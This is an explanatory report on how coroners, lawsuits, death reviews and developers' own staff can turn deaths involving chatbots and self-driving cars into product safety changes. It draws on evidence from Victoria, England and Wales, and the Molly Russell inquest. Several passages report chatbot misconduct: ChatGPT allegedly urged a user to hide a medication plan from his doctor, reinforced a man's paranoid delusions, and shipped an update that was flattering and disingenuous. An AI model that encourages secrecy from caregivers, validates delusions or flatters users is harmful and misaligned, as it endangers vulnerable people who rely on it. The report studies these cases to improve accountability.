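# How investigations of deaths involving AI systems can lead to safety changes at AI developers

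## How a death is investigated and how a finding can reach an AI developer

In most countries, a public official investigates how a violent, unnatural or unexplained death happened. In recent years, some of these deaths have involved AI systems. Some people died after confiding in a chatbot such as ChatGPT or taking its advice, and others died in collisions with cars that were driving themselves. An AI developer, a company such as OpenAI, Google or Character.AI that builds such a system and decides how it behaves, can change its product for every user at once. A finding about one death could therefore protect many people if it reaches the developer and the developer acts on it. No single body is responsible for making sure that happens. Depending on the country and the kind of death, the investigator may be a coroner, a doctor, a crash investigator, a lawyer for the family or an employee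 of the developer, and most of them cannot make a developer change anything.

### What part the AI system played

The simplest way for an AI system to be involved in a death is by physically controlling a machine. When software drives a car that hits someone, the car's recordings show what it detected and when it braked. The software is part of the chain of events, much as a failed brake would be.

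With a chatbot, a person's decision nearly always comes between the conversation and the death. Sometimes the link is information the chatbot gave that person, as alleged in a lawsuit over Bowen Wan, who died in February 2026 aged 31. According to Astro Awani's *OpenAI berdepan saman baharu susulan kematian pengguna ChatGPT*, a Malaysian news report, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT proposed an aggressive schedule for stopping a prescribed medicine and encouraged Wan to keep the plan from the treating doctor.

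In other cases the chatbot supplied no decisive fact, but it influenced a person already at risk or failed to get help to them. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but kept them from her therapist, parents and best friend. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), ChatGPT did not encourage her to kill herself, but it did not alert anyone to the danger, which a human therapist would have had to do. Whether that omission counts as a contribution to her death depends on what one thinks the developer owed her.

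A developer may also have warning signs that a user will hurt someone else. On 10 February 2026, a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them children. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for worrying content and closed it the previous June without telling the police, according to Global News' *Inquest into Tumbler Ridge shooting will go ahead, B.C. chief coroner says*. The important questions in a case like this are what the company knew and whom it should have told, regardless of whether the victims had ever used ChatGPT.

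Some deaths belong under two of these headings. Axios also mentions a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. An investigator of those deaths would have to look at both what the chatbot wrote and what the company could have noticed.

### Who investigates

In England and Wales the coroner is a judge. In the United States, voters in many counties elect the coroner, and most states do not require the coroner to be a physician, according to *Coroner and Medical Examiner Laws*, a guide from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A medical examiner does much the same job but is a physician, is usually appointed, and in nearly all places has further training in forensic pathology or a related field. American coroners and medical examiners both determine the cause of death, which is the injury or disease, and the manner of death: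 natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined.

How well they can do this varies widely. In 2018, more than 2,000 American offices received 1.3 million reports of deaths and investigated 605,000 of them in depth, according to the National Academies' *Strengthening the U.S. Medicolegal Death Investigation System* (2025). Only about 43 percent of the offices had a computerised system for managing their information, and a quarter had no internet access except through someone's personal device. An Alabama coroner told the study's committee that some of her colleagues had no office, vehicle or computer. Medical examiners, who cover about two thirds of the population, tend to be better equipped. But New York City had only 18 of them, just over half its 2021 number, and had stopped doing autopsies on suspected drug overdoses. Few of these offices seem likely to pursue a technology company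 for a dead person's chat log, the stored record of that person's conversations with a chatbot.

An inquest is a coroner's public hearing. In England and Wales, it must establish who the person was and how, when and where they died. It may not find anyone civilly liable or name anyone as criminally liable. Kirton-Darling (2023), in *Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision*, warns that this list alone gives a misleading impression of an inquest. The coroner hears evidence in public, the family can take part, and the questions may go further than the verdict strictly needs.

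The coroner largely decides how much further an inquest goes. One of Kirton-Darling's examples is Jodey Whiting, who died in 2017 shortly after a government department wrongly stopped her sickness benefit. Her inquest lasted 37 minutes by her mother's account, and the coroner considered the department's decisions outside the court's remit. Her mother had to go to the Court of Appeal to win a fresh inquest, in 2023. A coroner who took the same view of a chatbot would record a suicide without examining the developer's role.

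Inquests in British Columbia have a jury of five to seven members of the public, who can make recommendations. Three weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the province's chief coroner ordered an inquest into the deaths (BC Coroners Service, *Chief coroner's statement on Tumbler Ridge*, 2026).

Most deaths in the United States get no public hearing of this kind. Inquests have become rarer, though counties in 28 states still use them, according to Evans's 2021 law review note, *Do Not Resuscitate*. They declined partly because nineteenth-century doctors objected to coroners who ignored medical evidence, and states gradually moved the work to medical examiners, who now serve 23 states and the District of Columbia. A medical examiner usually works from the body, the scene and the records, and certifies the death without calling witnesses in public.

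Where American inquests are still held, they often concern deaths involving the police. King County, which includes Seattle, runs an inquest programme for deaths involving law enforcement. Even in these cases, it ordinarily holds no hearing if the person died of natural causes, a traffic accident, an overdose or suicide and no reasonable jury would find an officer criminally responsible. Apart from homicides, most deaths that families have blamed on chatbots or automated cars fall into those four categories. American inquests once had a wider role. Evans describes coroners in the early twentieth century who used them to warn communities about health hazards, and whose files on workplace deaths gave labour activists evidence against dangerous employers.

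Some inquiries aim mainly to prevent similar deaths. A death-review committee is a standing group of doctors, police officers, social workers and other professionals. It examines one kind of death, such as the deaths of children, and usually works in confidence. Safety investigators are specialist agencies that investigate accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates selected transport crashes and issues recommendations that it cannot enforce. Its remit does not cover a death that follows a conversation with a chatbot.

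The remaining route is the civil lawsuit, which in the United States has served much of the purpose an inquest might have served for chatbot deaths. When a family sues the developer, the court can compel the company to hand over documents. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. The company answered that his full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused his death. It added that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). A lawsuit can thus make a chat log public, though each side will quote the parts that help its case.

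Unlike a coroner, a court can also order a company to change its conduct. Tech Justice Law, which brings such cases for families, has asked for both such an order and money in a suit that is now part of a joint proceeding in San Francisco. The group filed three more suits there in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). Governments can sue too, and in July British Columbia was preparing its own case over Tumbler Ridge, according to *B.C. prepping lawsuit against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge tragedy, attorney general says* (Weichel, 2026). But a settlement can end a case before a court decides what happened, and the parties may keep its terms confidential.

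The developer's own staff are best placed to investigate, because the company already holds whatever records exist of the chat, the model version and the safety flags. But they may not have the time. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team responsible for searching millions of ChatGPT messages and unable to keep up with the disturbing ones. A company review can lead directly to a product change, without a hearing or correspondence. It can also lead to no change, and in either case people outside the company may never learn that the review took place.

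### Six steps from a death to a safer product

Whichever inquiry takes up a death, six things have to happen before other users are any safer for it.

1. Somebody notices that the death involved an AI system. Sophie Rottenberg's parents found her conversations with ChatGPT five months after she died. A standard US death certificate has no entry for chatbot use, so national statistics cannot reveal a pattern. They can when the right facts are on the form. The National Academies retell how Susan Baker, then an autopsy technician, suspected in 1979 that infants died in car crashes at higher rates than older children. She confirmed it from death-certificate data in about ten minutes, and laws requiring infant car seats eventually followed.

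2. Somebody preserves the records and obtains them. For a car these are mainly sensor and software data, and for a chatbot the chat log, which privacy law or routine deletion may put out of reach. Possession is only a start. In the Wan case the plaintiffs' allegations rest on a review of more than 270,000 logged messages.

3. Somebody assesses whether the system contributed. The usual question is whether it was a contributory cause, something that helped to bring the death about without being the only cause. Raine's parents and OpenAI drew opposite conclusions from the same conversations.

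4. Somebody sends the concern to an organisation able to act on it. A coroner in England and Wales does this with a Prevention of Future Deaths (PFD) report, and the risk it describes need not have contributed to the death under investigation, as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *FAQs* explain. Such a coroner can therefore warn a developer even when the third step has produced no clear answer. An American death certificate goes to the state health department and on into national statistics, and the company that made the product does not get a copy.

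5. The organisation answers. The recipient of a PFD report has a legal duty to reply within 56 days, but the reply may be an explanation of why it will do nothing.

6. Somebody other than the company checks that the change exists and that it works. Only then is it a verified change. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, a child safety group, published its tests of ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's version for younger users. Guardrails that were supposed to be in the product did not work as promised, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, and the chatbot failed in five key areas, as Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported. An announcement alone would have left parents with the opposite impression.

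### What a developer can change

The last step is much easier for some changes than for others. A chatbot developer has roughly six options.

| Change | How it works | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The developer trains the model further so that its replies differ, for example so that it stops agreeing with a user's delusions | The replies to test conversations, which vary from one attempt to the next |
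| Classifier | A separate program scores messages for signs of danger and can trigger a block, a helpline message or a review by staff | Whether test messages set it off, but not how the company chose the threshold |
| Routing | The service passes a risky conversation to a different model that handles such conversations better | Often nothing, unless the service shows which model is replying |
| Age limits | The service keeps children out or gives them a restricted version | Whether a child's account gets the restrictions and whether they hold |
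| Alerts to others | The company contacts a parent, a chosen contact or the police | The written policy, but rarely the individual alerts |
| Withdrawal | The company removes a model version or a feature | Whether it has gone |

For automated vehicles, the nearest equivalents are updating the software, limiting where or when the cars may drive themselves, and taking them off the road.

In September 2025, ChatGPT directed users to crisis hotlines when they expressed suicidal intent, but OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police. Axios reported that the company cited privacy as its reason. An alert might have brought help to Sophie Rottenberg. But people who confide in a chatbot because nobody else will hear of it might stop confiding at all if it could send alerts.

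Even a change that anyone can confirm may have had nothing to do with a death. In late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after about a week because, it said, the update had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". Lawdragon (2026), in an article on the website of a law firm that represents plaintiffs, notes that this was less than three weeks after Adam Raine died. The timing suggests a possible link, but his parents did not sue until that August, and OpenAI gave the model's flattery as its reason. Showing that a death led to a change requires evidence that connects them, such as a reply to a coroner, a court filing or an internal document.

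## What happened to coroners' warnings in Victoria and in England and Wales

England and Wales, which share one coroner system, and the Australian state of Victoria both require organisations to reply in writing to a coroner's warning, though not to act on it. A reply can connect a safety change to a particular death. Researchers have followed up many of these warnings. Most went to hospitals, government departments and other public bodies, and hardly any went to technology companies, but this research is still the best evidence on whether requiring a reply leads organisations to make changes.

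### The rules in England and Wales

The Chief Coroner's *Chapter 16*, part of a handbook for coroners in England and Wales, sets out when a coroner must write a PFD report. Something in the investigation must raise a concern that other people could die, and the coroner must believe that somebody should act to reduce the risk. The first requirement is fairly easy to meet. The concern can arise at any stage of the investigation and can have little to do with the cause of death. For example, one report after the Grenfell Tower fire in London raised the survivors' need for mental health support.

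Whether somebody should act is a matter of opinion, and judges have held that two coroners could reach opposite conclusions on the same facts without either being wrong. A coroner may also consider whether the recipient of a warning is realistically likely to act. Coroners have no duty to look for wider dangers and should not prolong an inquest to hear about them, so a coroner who never sees the chat log may have nothing to report.

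Coroners write these reports after only a small fraction of deaths. In 2024 they learned of 174,900 deaths and issued 713 reports, according to the Chief Coroner's annual report, which Davies-Jones sent to a parliamentary committee (*Publication of the Chief Coroner’s Annual Report for 2024*, 2025). The number of reports fell to 654 in 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Coroners statistics 2025 England and Wales*.

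A PFD report identifies a concern and leaves the remedy to the recipient. A coroner could tell a developer that its chatbot kept discussing suicide with a child, but could not tell it to end such conversations or alert parents. The coroner may suggest that the company review a procedure, but may not say what the review should conclude. This means coroners do not have to design products they know little about, and the recipient can decide how much to do.

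The coroner can extend the 56-day deadline for a reply. A recipient that has acted or plans to act must give details and a timetable. One that thinks the coroner has misunderstood the facts can only say so in its reply, because the coroner has no power to withdraw a report.

If the organisation has already dealt with the danger, the coroner should not write to it. The Chief Coroner notes that circumstances have often changed a good deal by the time of the final hearing. The number of PFD reports therefore understates the influence of inquests, since some organisations will have acted because a hearing was coming. The same rule gives a developer a reason to announce a change just before the hearing. The coroner then has to decide whether the change is adequate, which is hard to judge when the developer has retrained a model whose replies vary. If a local fix leaves a wider problem, the coroner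 can still write to a national body.

After sending the report, the coroner may not chase a missing reply or ask for more detail when a reply is vague. The coroner can only tell the family, in neutral terms, that the organisation has broken the law, or pass a poor reply to somebody who might find it useful, such as a regulator. In the annual report that Davies-Jones forwarded, the Chief Coroner, Alexia Durran, defended this limit by saying that coroners are "judges, not regulators". She also acknowledged that coroners have no means of enforcement, so some replies never come.

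### What organisations did in Victoria

Victorian coroners can go further and recommend a specific action. Since November 2009, an organisation that receives a recommendation has had three months to reply in writing, and the coroners' court must publish the reply online. The state government introduced the duty to reply because of concerns that organisations were ignoring coroners.

*What happens to coroners' recommendations for improving public health and safety?* (Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) covers the first 33 months. Official replies could be vague, so the researchers instead asked the most senior person they could find in each organisation who knew what it had done to complete an online survey, at least six months after the coroner's findings. They approached 153 organisations, and 90 took part. They invited only organisations that had already sent their official reply, so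 the 63 that did not take part had still replied to the coroner.

The 90 organisations had received 164 recommendations, arising from 86 deaths. They reported that they had:

- implemented 60 of them (37 percent) in response to the coroner
- already taken the recommended action in 59 cases (36 percent), for other reasons
- rejected 45 (27 percent)

Organisations most often rejected a recommendation because they thought it impractical, a reason they rated as important in 18 of the 45 cases. They considered the recommendation irrelevant to their work in 16 cases, too expensive in 11 and unclear in three. Some of these objections may have been sound, because a coroner sees the harm in one case and is badly placed to judge what a remedy would cost. But the organisation has to pay for the remedy and so has a motive to exaggerate its cost, and Sutherland and colleagues did not check which objections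 were justified.

In 59 cases, organisations had acted before the recommendation arrived. An internal investigation most often prompted the change, in 28 cases, and organisations credited the coroner's investigation in 12. Adding those 12 to the 60 implemented recommendations brings the share in which a coroner helped to cause a change to 44 percent. But the organisations' own investigations were evidently important too, and they usually finished before the coroner's.

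It is much less clear that organisations acted because they had a duty to reply. They implemented 60 recommendations, and for 31 of these they rated the mandatory, published reply as an important reason. Those 31 are fewer than one in five of all the recommendations, and organisations might have acted on them anyway, since they nearly always gave preventing another death as a reason too. A 2008 study by Watterson and colleagues, published before the duty existed, found that Victorian organisations accepted 39 percent of recommendations in whole or in part. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the 2008 study could not establish what had happened to another third of the recommendations, but they provide no evidence that the duty raised the rate.

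The results probably also overstate how much organisations did, because they described their own conduct and nobody inspected the changes. For nine of the 60 recommendations counted as implemented, the organisation had decided to act but was still considering how. Sutherland and colleagues treat the shares for implemented and already completed actions as upper limits. Of the 90 respondents, 67 thought the duty to reply was a good idea, but only 43 expected it to reduce deaths and injuries.

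An AI developer would be an unusual recipient of a coroner's recommendation, since only five of the 90 organisations in the study were private companies. Organisations typically responded with a training programme or a new written policy, and they changed equipment or a product in response to only five recommendations. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether a coroner could persuade a company to change something it sells.

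### Missing replies

Researchers have not surveyed recipients in England and Wales in the same way. Most have counted the replies on the judiciary's website. *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants* (Anis, Heneghan and colleagues, 2021) examined 113 PFD reports from 2013 to 2019 about medicines that prevent blood clots. Coroners sent these reports to recipients 181 times. The website had an on-time reply in 29 percent of these cases and a late reply in 11 percent, and the researchers found none for the other 60 percent. Only one of the four private companies that received a report had a published reply.

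*A systematic narrative review of coroners' prevention of future deaths reports (PFDs)* (Bremner, Heneghan and colleagues, 2023) collected 17 studies of PFD reports, and the studies' results vary widely. Only about 1 percent of maternal deaths had led to a PFD report, according to King's College London's press release *Coroners' advice to prevent future maternal deaths ignored* (2025), though a separate confidential enquiry also examines these deaths.

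| Deaths covered | Published replies found | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed sample of 50 reports | 37% | Bremner and colleagues |
| Maternal deaths, 2013–2023 | 38% | King's College London |
| Anticoagulants, 2013–2019 | 40% | Anis and colleagues |
| Opioids | 47% | Bremner and colleagues |
| All medicines, 2013–2022 | 49% | Bremner and colleagues |
| All 4,001 reports, 2013–2022 | 64% | Bremner and colleagues |
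| Hospital, community and emergency care, 159 reports | About 80% | Bremner and colleagues |

The response rates differ partly because researchers counted replies differently. Some counted a report as answered if any recipient had replied, while others counted each recipient separately, which gives a lower figure when a coroner writes to several organisations and only some reply.

A more serious problem is that a reply missing from the website may still have been sent. The coroner has to forward it to the Chief Coroner's office, which has to upload it, and the sender can object to publication. The count of reports on maternal deaths could therefore show only that 62 percent had no reply online, but the press release from King's College London describes those reports as "unanswered", and its headline says coroners' advice is being ignored.

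Official figures suggest that far fewer organisations fail to reply. Since the end of 2024, the Chief Coroner has named organisations whose replies are overdue, after checking with coroners' offices that no reply has arrived. The Chief Coroner's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) lists 25 reports with replies due in 2024, 21 in 2025 and three in 2026 up to mid-June. Coroners issued 713 reports in 2024, so the 25 equal less than 4 percent of a year's total.

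The contrast with the academic studies is partly because most of the reports in those studies predate the lists. Naming organisations may also have prompted replies. Durran reported that some overdue replies arrived after she published the first list, although 16 of the 2024 reports still lacked at least one reply when her annual report came out in September 2025. The lists do not measure how many organisations met the deadline, because they leave out late replies that arrived before publication.

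The Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for policy on coroners, is named for seven of the 25 reports on the first list. The only online platform on any of the lists is Quora, a question-and-answer website, whose reply was due in June 2024. Other technology companies have replied to coroners, including Google in the case of Leo Barber and platforms after the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell.

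### What the replies contain

An organisation can meet its legal duty to reply to a PFD report without changing anything. Baker and colleagues (2023) read 210 organisations' replies to PFD reports about deaths linked to mental health. Many were generic, cited existing policies that would not have prevented the death, or blamed another organisation, according to the summary in *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services*. An AI developer could easily reply the same way, by quoting its usage policy or blaming a parent, a clinic or an app store.

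A service may fail to introduce even the specific measures it promises a coroner. The Independent Advisory Panel on Deaths in Custody's *More than a paper exercise* (2023) describes a death that was followed, soon after the inquest, by a similar one. The second inquest found that the service had not introduced the measures it had promised in its reply to the first coroner. The first person's family learned of this only because of the second death.

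The panel also heard of reports that did change practice. Jimmy Mubenga died in October 2010 while custody officers were restraining him on an aircraft during his removal from the country. After the coroner raised concerns about the methods of restraint, the Home Office, the interior ministry, reviewed its use of force and introduced a new manual for escorting people safely. In 2016, a detainee who had come from prison killed Tarek Chowdhury at an immigration removal centre. The coroner's concern about how information passed between the prison and immigration detention systems prompted the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice to sign a data-sharing agreement in 2021. The Home Office supplied both examples, but each links a particular report to a specific measure that others could look up.

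In a 2020 survey of coroners cited by the Independent Advisory Panel on Deaths in Custody, 55 percent agreed that PFD reports are effective in preventing deaths, 31 percent were unsure and 14 percent disagreed. *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths?* (Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) reviews eight studies of reports on suicide and mental health. It concludes that the reports are good at identifying what goes wrong, but that their effect on later deaths remains unclear because nobody tracks the outcomes.

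### Repeated warnings about one substance

The clearest example of many warnings having little combined effect concerns one substance and the online forums that promote its use for suicide. *Missed chances, lost lives*, which the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, published with bereaved families in October 2025, links the substance to at least 133 deaths in the United Kingdom. The charity found 47 PFD reports on deaths connected to the substance or to suicide forums, and 40 of those reports raised specific concerns about one or both.

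Coroners sent these warnings to the right level of government. The health department, the Home Office and the department responsible for online safety received PFD reports 43 times, and those reports raised concerns about the substance or the forums 65 times. One coroner wrote eight reports about such deaths. Of 60 government departments and other large public bodies that coroners had written to, 39 had a published reply by September 2025. The charity acknowledges that slow uploading might explain some of the missing replies.

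In the published replies, departments answered repeatedly without resolving the concern. Replies about the forums nearly always pointed to legislation in preparation, first a policy paper, then the Online Safety Bill, then the Act that Parliament passed in 2023, and many used the same template. The health department wrote in April 2021 that it had already made significant progress in limiting the availability of the substance. The charity found 15 further PFD reports about deaths connected to the substance after that date. Responsibility was also split. The Home Office oversees the law that governs sales of the substance, but it gave evidence at one inquest that the law's policy aims concerned terrorism and did not include suicide prevention.

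Companies' replies were mixed. One supplier told a coroner that it had stopped selling the substance in April 2020, as soon as it learned that forums were recommending it. A large online marketplace replied in 2021 that it had banned sales worldwide two years earlier, yet PFD reports linked purchases there to deaths between February and August 2020. Some of those purchases may have been made before the ban, but a coroner who read only the company's reply would have had no reason to doubt that the ban was working.

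The Molly Rose Foundation is campaigning for a public inquiry, and its analysis cannot establish how many people faster action would have saved. The legislation that departments cited in their replies did have some effect. In 2025 Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, opened an investigation into the main forum, whose operators then said they were blocking British visitors. But coroners had been warning of the danger regularly since 2019. They wrote about individual deaths, departments answered each letter separately, and no public body was responsible for considering the letters together.

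The charity wants a new independent body to do that job, with legal powers to demand information and follow up on promises. The government has no plan to create one. According to *Publication alone can't guarantee wider learning from student deaths* (Roberts, 2026), the Ministry of Justice told Parliament in September 2026 that it does not centrally monitor what organisations do after PFD reports and does not intend to create a national strategy for learning from deaths. The ministry relies on bodies with expertise in each field, such as the health department, which tracks the reports relevant to it.

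That arrangement works better for deaths in hospitals than for deaths involving chatbots. The Chief Coroner advises coroners to copy relevant reports routinely to health, prison and transport bodies, but the examples don't include Ofcom or any organisation responsible for AI. Coroners may still send Ofcom a copy, but each has to think of doing so.

### A record that others can search

An ignored report may still be useful later because it stays on a public website, where researchers, journalists and other coroners can find it. Several similar reports could reveal a danger that no single inquest would. Until recently, the reports were hard to use this way because many are scanned images without searchable text, and about 70 percent have no label for the type of death.

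*Automating thematic review of prevention of future deaths reports* (Osian, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a free program, the PFD Toolkit, that the researchers built to deal with this. It downloads the reports, converts scanned pages into text and uses a large language model to answer a question about each one. The researchers tested it on a task that the Office for National Statistics had done by hand: finding reports on suicides of people aged 18 or under. The program went through 4,730 reports in under six minutes and found 73, of which 62 fell within the period that the statisticians had covered. The statisticians, who had relied on the website's incomplete labels, had found 37.

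Three psychiatrists, who did not know the program's answers, then classified 146 reports, and their agreed classifications matched the program's 97 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the program was right about the reports it selected, but weaker evidence that it found every report it should have, because the psychiatrists saw only 73 of the more than 4,600 it had rejected.

Anyone could use the same method to search for deaths involving chatbots, as long as the coroner mentioned the chatbot in the report. Osian and colleagues note that coroners often leave out even the age of the person who died. Before publication, the Chief Coroner's office also usually removes the names of websites that a person used to plan a death. This protects readers, but it could also remove the name of the AI system from the public version.

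Search tools are also useful only if somebody uses them and has the authority to act on the results. The reports about the substance were public for years before a charity counted them.

### How many models fit into the delay

In Victoria, an average of 34.8 months passed between a death and the coroner's recommendations. AI developers have no fixed timetable for replacing their models, but a developer that replaced its main model once a year would go through 2.9 model generations in that time, and one that did so every six months would go through 5.8.

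England and Wales may be quicker. The average inquest took 31.3 weeks in 2025. The coroner should normally send any PFD report within ten working days, and the recipient then has 56 days to reply, so the whole process would take about nine and a half months. One study in the review by Bremner and colleagues found similar times for deaths involving medicines, with a median of 240 days from the death to the report and 53 days for the reply.

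| Period | Months | Generations if a new model comes every 12 months | Generations if a new model comes every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria, from death to recommendation | 34.8 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| England and Wales, average inquest, report and reply | 9.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The wait after a death involving a chatbot is probably longer than the average in the second row, which includes many simple inquests. A coroner usually has to pause while the police or another agency investigates, and a dispute over the chat log could add months.

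Even the shorter delay is much longer than some versions of an AI system stay in use. OpenAI withdrew the overly flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 after about a week. At Victoria's average pace, a coroner's recommendation about a death in that week would arrive around March 2028. Under the English rules, the coroner might not issue a report at all, because OpenAI had already removed that version.

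A warning can still be useful after a long delay. Sutherland and colleagues found that the recommendations organisations implemented had taken just as long as those they rejected. For a developer, it matters more whether the concern is about one model's replies or about a practice that continues after the model is replaced, such as how the company tests a release or when its staff review a flagged conversation. A concern about such a practice could still be accurate several models later.

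A coroner in England and Wales can also send a warning before the inquest ends if the danger is urgent and the point is narrow enough to consider separately, as happened after the Grenfell Tower fire. The coroner must first consider all the available evidence relevant to that point. If the death involved a chatbot, the coroner would need to obtain the chat log within weeks of the death.

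## The Molly Russell inquest and the platforms' replies

Before chatbots, coroners dealt with another kind of AI system, the algorithms that social media companies use to choose posts for each user. The first inquest to examine them closely was into the death of Molly Russell, from Harrow in London, who died in November 2017 aged 14. It did not finish until September 2022, partly because the coroner had to wait for records of what she had seen. The algorithms selected other people's posts and did not converse with her as a chatbot would. But the companies held the evidence, as an AI developer holds chat logs, and they had to answer the coroner's PFD report in writing.

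### Getting the records

In the six months before she died, Molly saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts. Of these, 2,100 were about depression, self-harm or suicide, according to *Molly's Inquest*, a daily account of the hearing by the Molly Rose Foundation, the charity her family and friends founded. That is about one post in eight, or more than 11 a day. The figures leave out posts she looked at without responding, because Meta, Instagram's owner, never supplied a full record of what it had shown her. She also used Pinterest, where users collect images. The company sent her emails with titles such as "10 depression pins you might like", according to The Independent's *Molly Russell*.

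Pinterest disclosed its records promptly and all at once, according to Varney (2022), in *A family's battle against the tech giants*, an account by the family's lawyer. They included each image, when Molly saw it and whether she saved it, enlarged it or only paused on it. Meta's disclosure took much longer:

- **September 2020:** The family's lawyers received a first, partly redacted batch the night before a preliminary hearing.
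- **February 2021:** Meta would discuss problems with opening its spreadsheets but not what other data it might hold, as the family's barrister told the coroner.
- **February 2022:** The coroner, Andrew Walker, ordered Meta to disclose what its algorithms had shown Molly or how they had chosen it. The order also covered company research and posts from private accounts.
- **March 2022:** Meta handed over the equivalent of 36,000 pages, too late for the lawyers to read them before the hearing in April. Walker postponed it.
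- **August 2022:** Less than a month before the new date, Meta disclosed more than 1,200 further posts, including some of the most distressing videos.

Meta argued that data protection law prevented it from releasing some of this material, which included other people's private posts. It eventually released the material with redactions, which the family's lawyers said it could have done all along, according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell's family deeply disappointed by inquest adjournment* (2022). Most of the published detail comes from the family's side. Meta said it had engaged with the inquest at great speed, but Molly's father, Ian Russell, rejected that claim in The Independent's *Molly Russell's father slams Facebook's 'shameful' evidence 'dump' after inquest delay*.

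The family also needed lawyers who could keep asking for disclosure. According to Leigh Day's *Pre-inquest reviews into the death of Molly Russell* (2021), the Legal Aid Agency at first refused to pay for them because it said the inquest was not of wider public interest, and the family had to appeal. David Babbs, writing for the campaign group Clean Up the Internet, argues that without the disclosure the coroner might not have been able to reach his conclusion. Pinterest's records might have supported a finding about Pinterest, but the coroner would have known much less about Instagram.

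### What the coroner found

Pinterest's head of community operations, Judson Hoffman, told the inquest that the site had not been safe when Molly used it. Meta's head of health and wellbeing, Elizabeth Lagone, said the vast majority of the Instagram posts had been safe but conceded that some had broken the company's rules. Both apologised for what Molly had seen. A child psychiatrist, Navin Venugopal, gave expert evidence that the material had probably put her at risk and would have made her feel more hopeless.

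Walker concluded that Molly died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. His PFD report, *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, describes how the algorithms produced "binge periods" of posts, some of which she had not requested. Some posts romanticised self-harm, and others discouraged her from talking to people who might have helped. He found that this material had likely contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way", the threshold for a contributory cause.

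Walker found that technology platforms' content helped to cause Molly's death. In his conclusion he also named her depression, which made her more vulnerable to what she saw. Her family said the inquest had formally held the platforms responsible for a child's death, but Walker made no finding of legal liability.

### Six concerns and five replies

Walker sent the report on 13 October 2022 to Meta, Pinterest, Snap, Twitter and the government department responsible for digital policy. It listed six concerns:

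1. Adults and children used the same platforms, with no separate areas.
2. The platforms did not verify a user's age at registration.
3. They did not control content to suit the user's age.
4. They used algorithms to provide content together with adverts.
5. Parents could not see or control what a child was viewing.
6. Parents could not link a child's account to their own in order to monitor it.

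The coroner recommended that the government consider new legislation, an independent regulator and rules on keeping a record of what a child has viewed. His only comment about the companies was that he saw no reason why they would not consider regulating themselves.

The coroner had found that algorithms gave a depressed child large amounts of depressing material, but none of his six concerns describes that problem directly. The fourth comes closest, but it mentions adverts, so a company could answer part of it by listing the products it does not advertise to teenagers, as Meta and Twitter both did.

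Four of the five recipients replied by the December deadline: Meta (*Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell*, 2022), Pinterest (*Regulation 28 Report concerning Molly Russell*, 2022), Snap (2022), and the minister responsible, Donelan (2022). Twitter replied in February with *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2023), after Walker granted an extension.

| Recipient | New action | Action already taken | No action |
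|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Tests of age checks and of tools for taking breaks; possible age limits on more kinds of content; no firm dates | Private accounts by default for under-18s, a filter on sensitive recommendations, prompts to change topic, parental supervision | No separate platform; no promise to stop ranking posts by likely interest |
| Pinterest | Five commitments for the end of 2023, including limits on depressive content for teenagers and outside testing | More than 50,000 blocked search terms; no targeted adverts for UK teenagers | No separate platform; better parental tools only under consideration |
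| Snap | Content controls for parents and a way for teenagers to tell parents about reports they make, "in the coming months" | Checks on public posts before they reach a large audience; a tool showing parents whom a child contacts | No separate platform; no new age check of its own |
| Twitter | Research on age checks, with no product or date | Filters on sensitive media and protected accounts by default for under-18s; helpline prompts | No separate platform; no linked parental accounts, only a guide to settings |
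| Government | A planned offence of encouraging self-harm; amendments to strengthen the Online Safety Bill | The bill itself, already before Parliament | No requirement for separate platforms; no answer on keeping records of what children view |

Pinterest's reply was the most useful to anyone checking it later. The company promised, for example, to test ways of stopping "more like this" suggestions after a teenager viewed a depressive image. It had also begun to remove jokes and artwork about self-harm that it had previously only made harder to find. Pinterest said the evidence at the inquest had reinforced the need for care with depressive content, so its letter links specific changes to Molly's death.

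Most of Meta's letter describes tools that it had introduced before Walker wrote the report, so the report cannot have prompted them. Some may have been responses to Molly Russell's death or the publicity about it, since Meta had changed Instagram's content policies between 2017 and the hearing, and many platforms added safety features for self-harm content in 2019. Twitter had less information than the others because it had not been a formal participant in the inquest, and it wrote that it had been unable to consider the evidence.

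The Molly Rose Foundation's *MRF Comments On Social Media Responses To Prevention Of Future Deaths Report* called the replies "underwhelming and unsurprising". The foundation complained that the companies gave no way to measure whether their proposals worked, but credited Pinterest for planning to bring in an outside checker. The family's lawyer added that content of the kind Molly had seen was still on Instagram and that neither Meta nor the government had addressed this.

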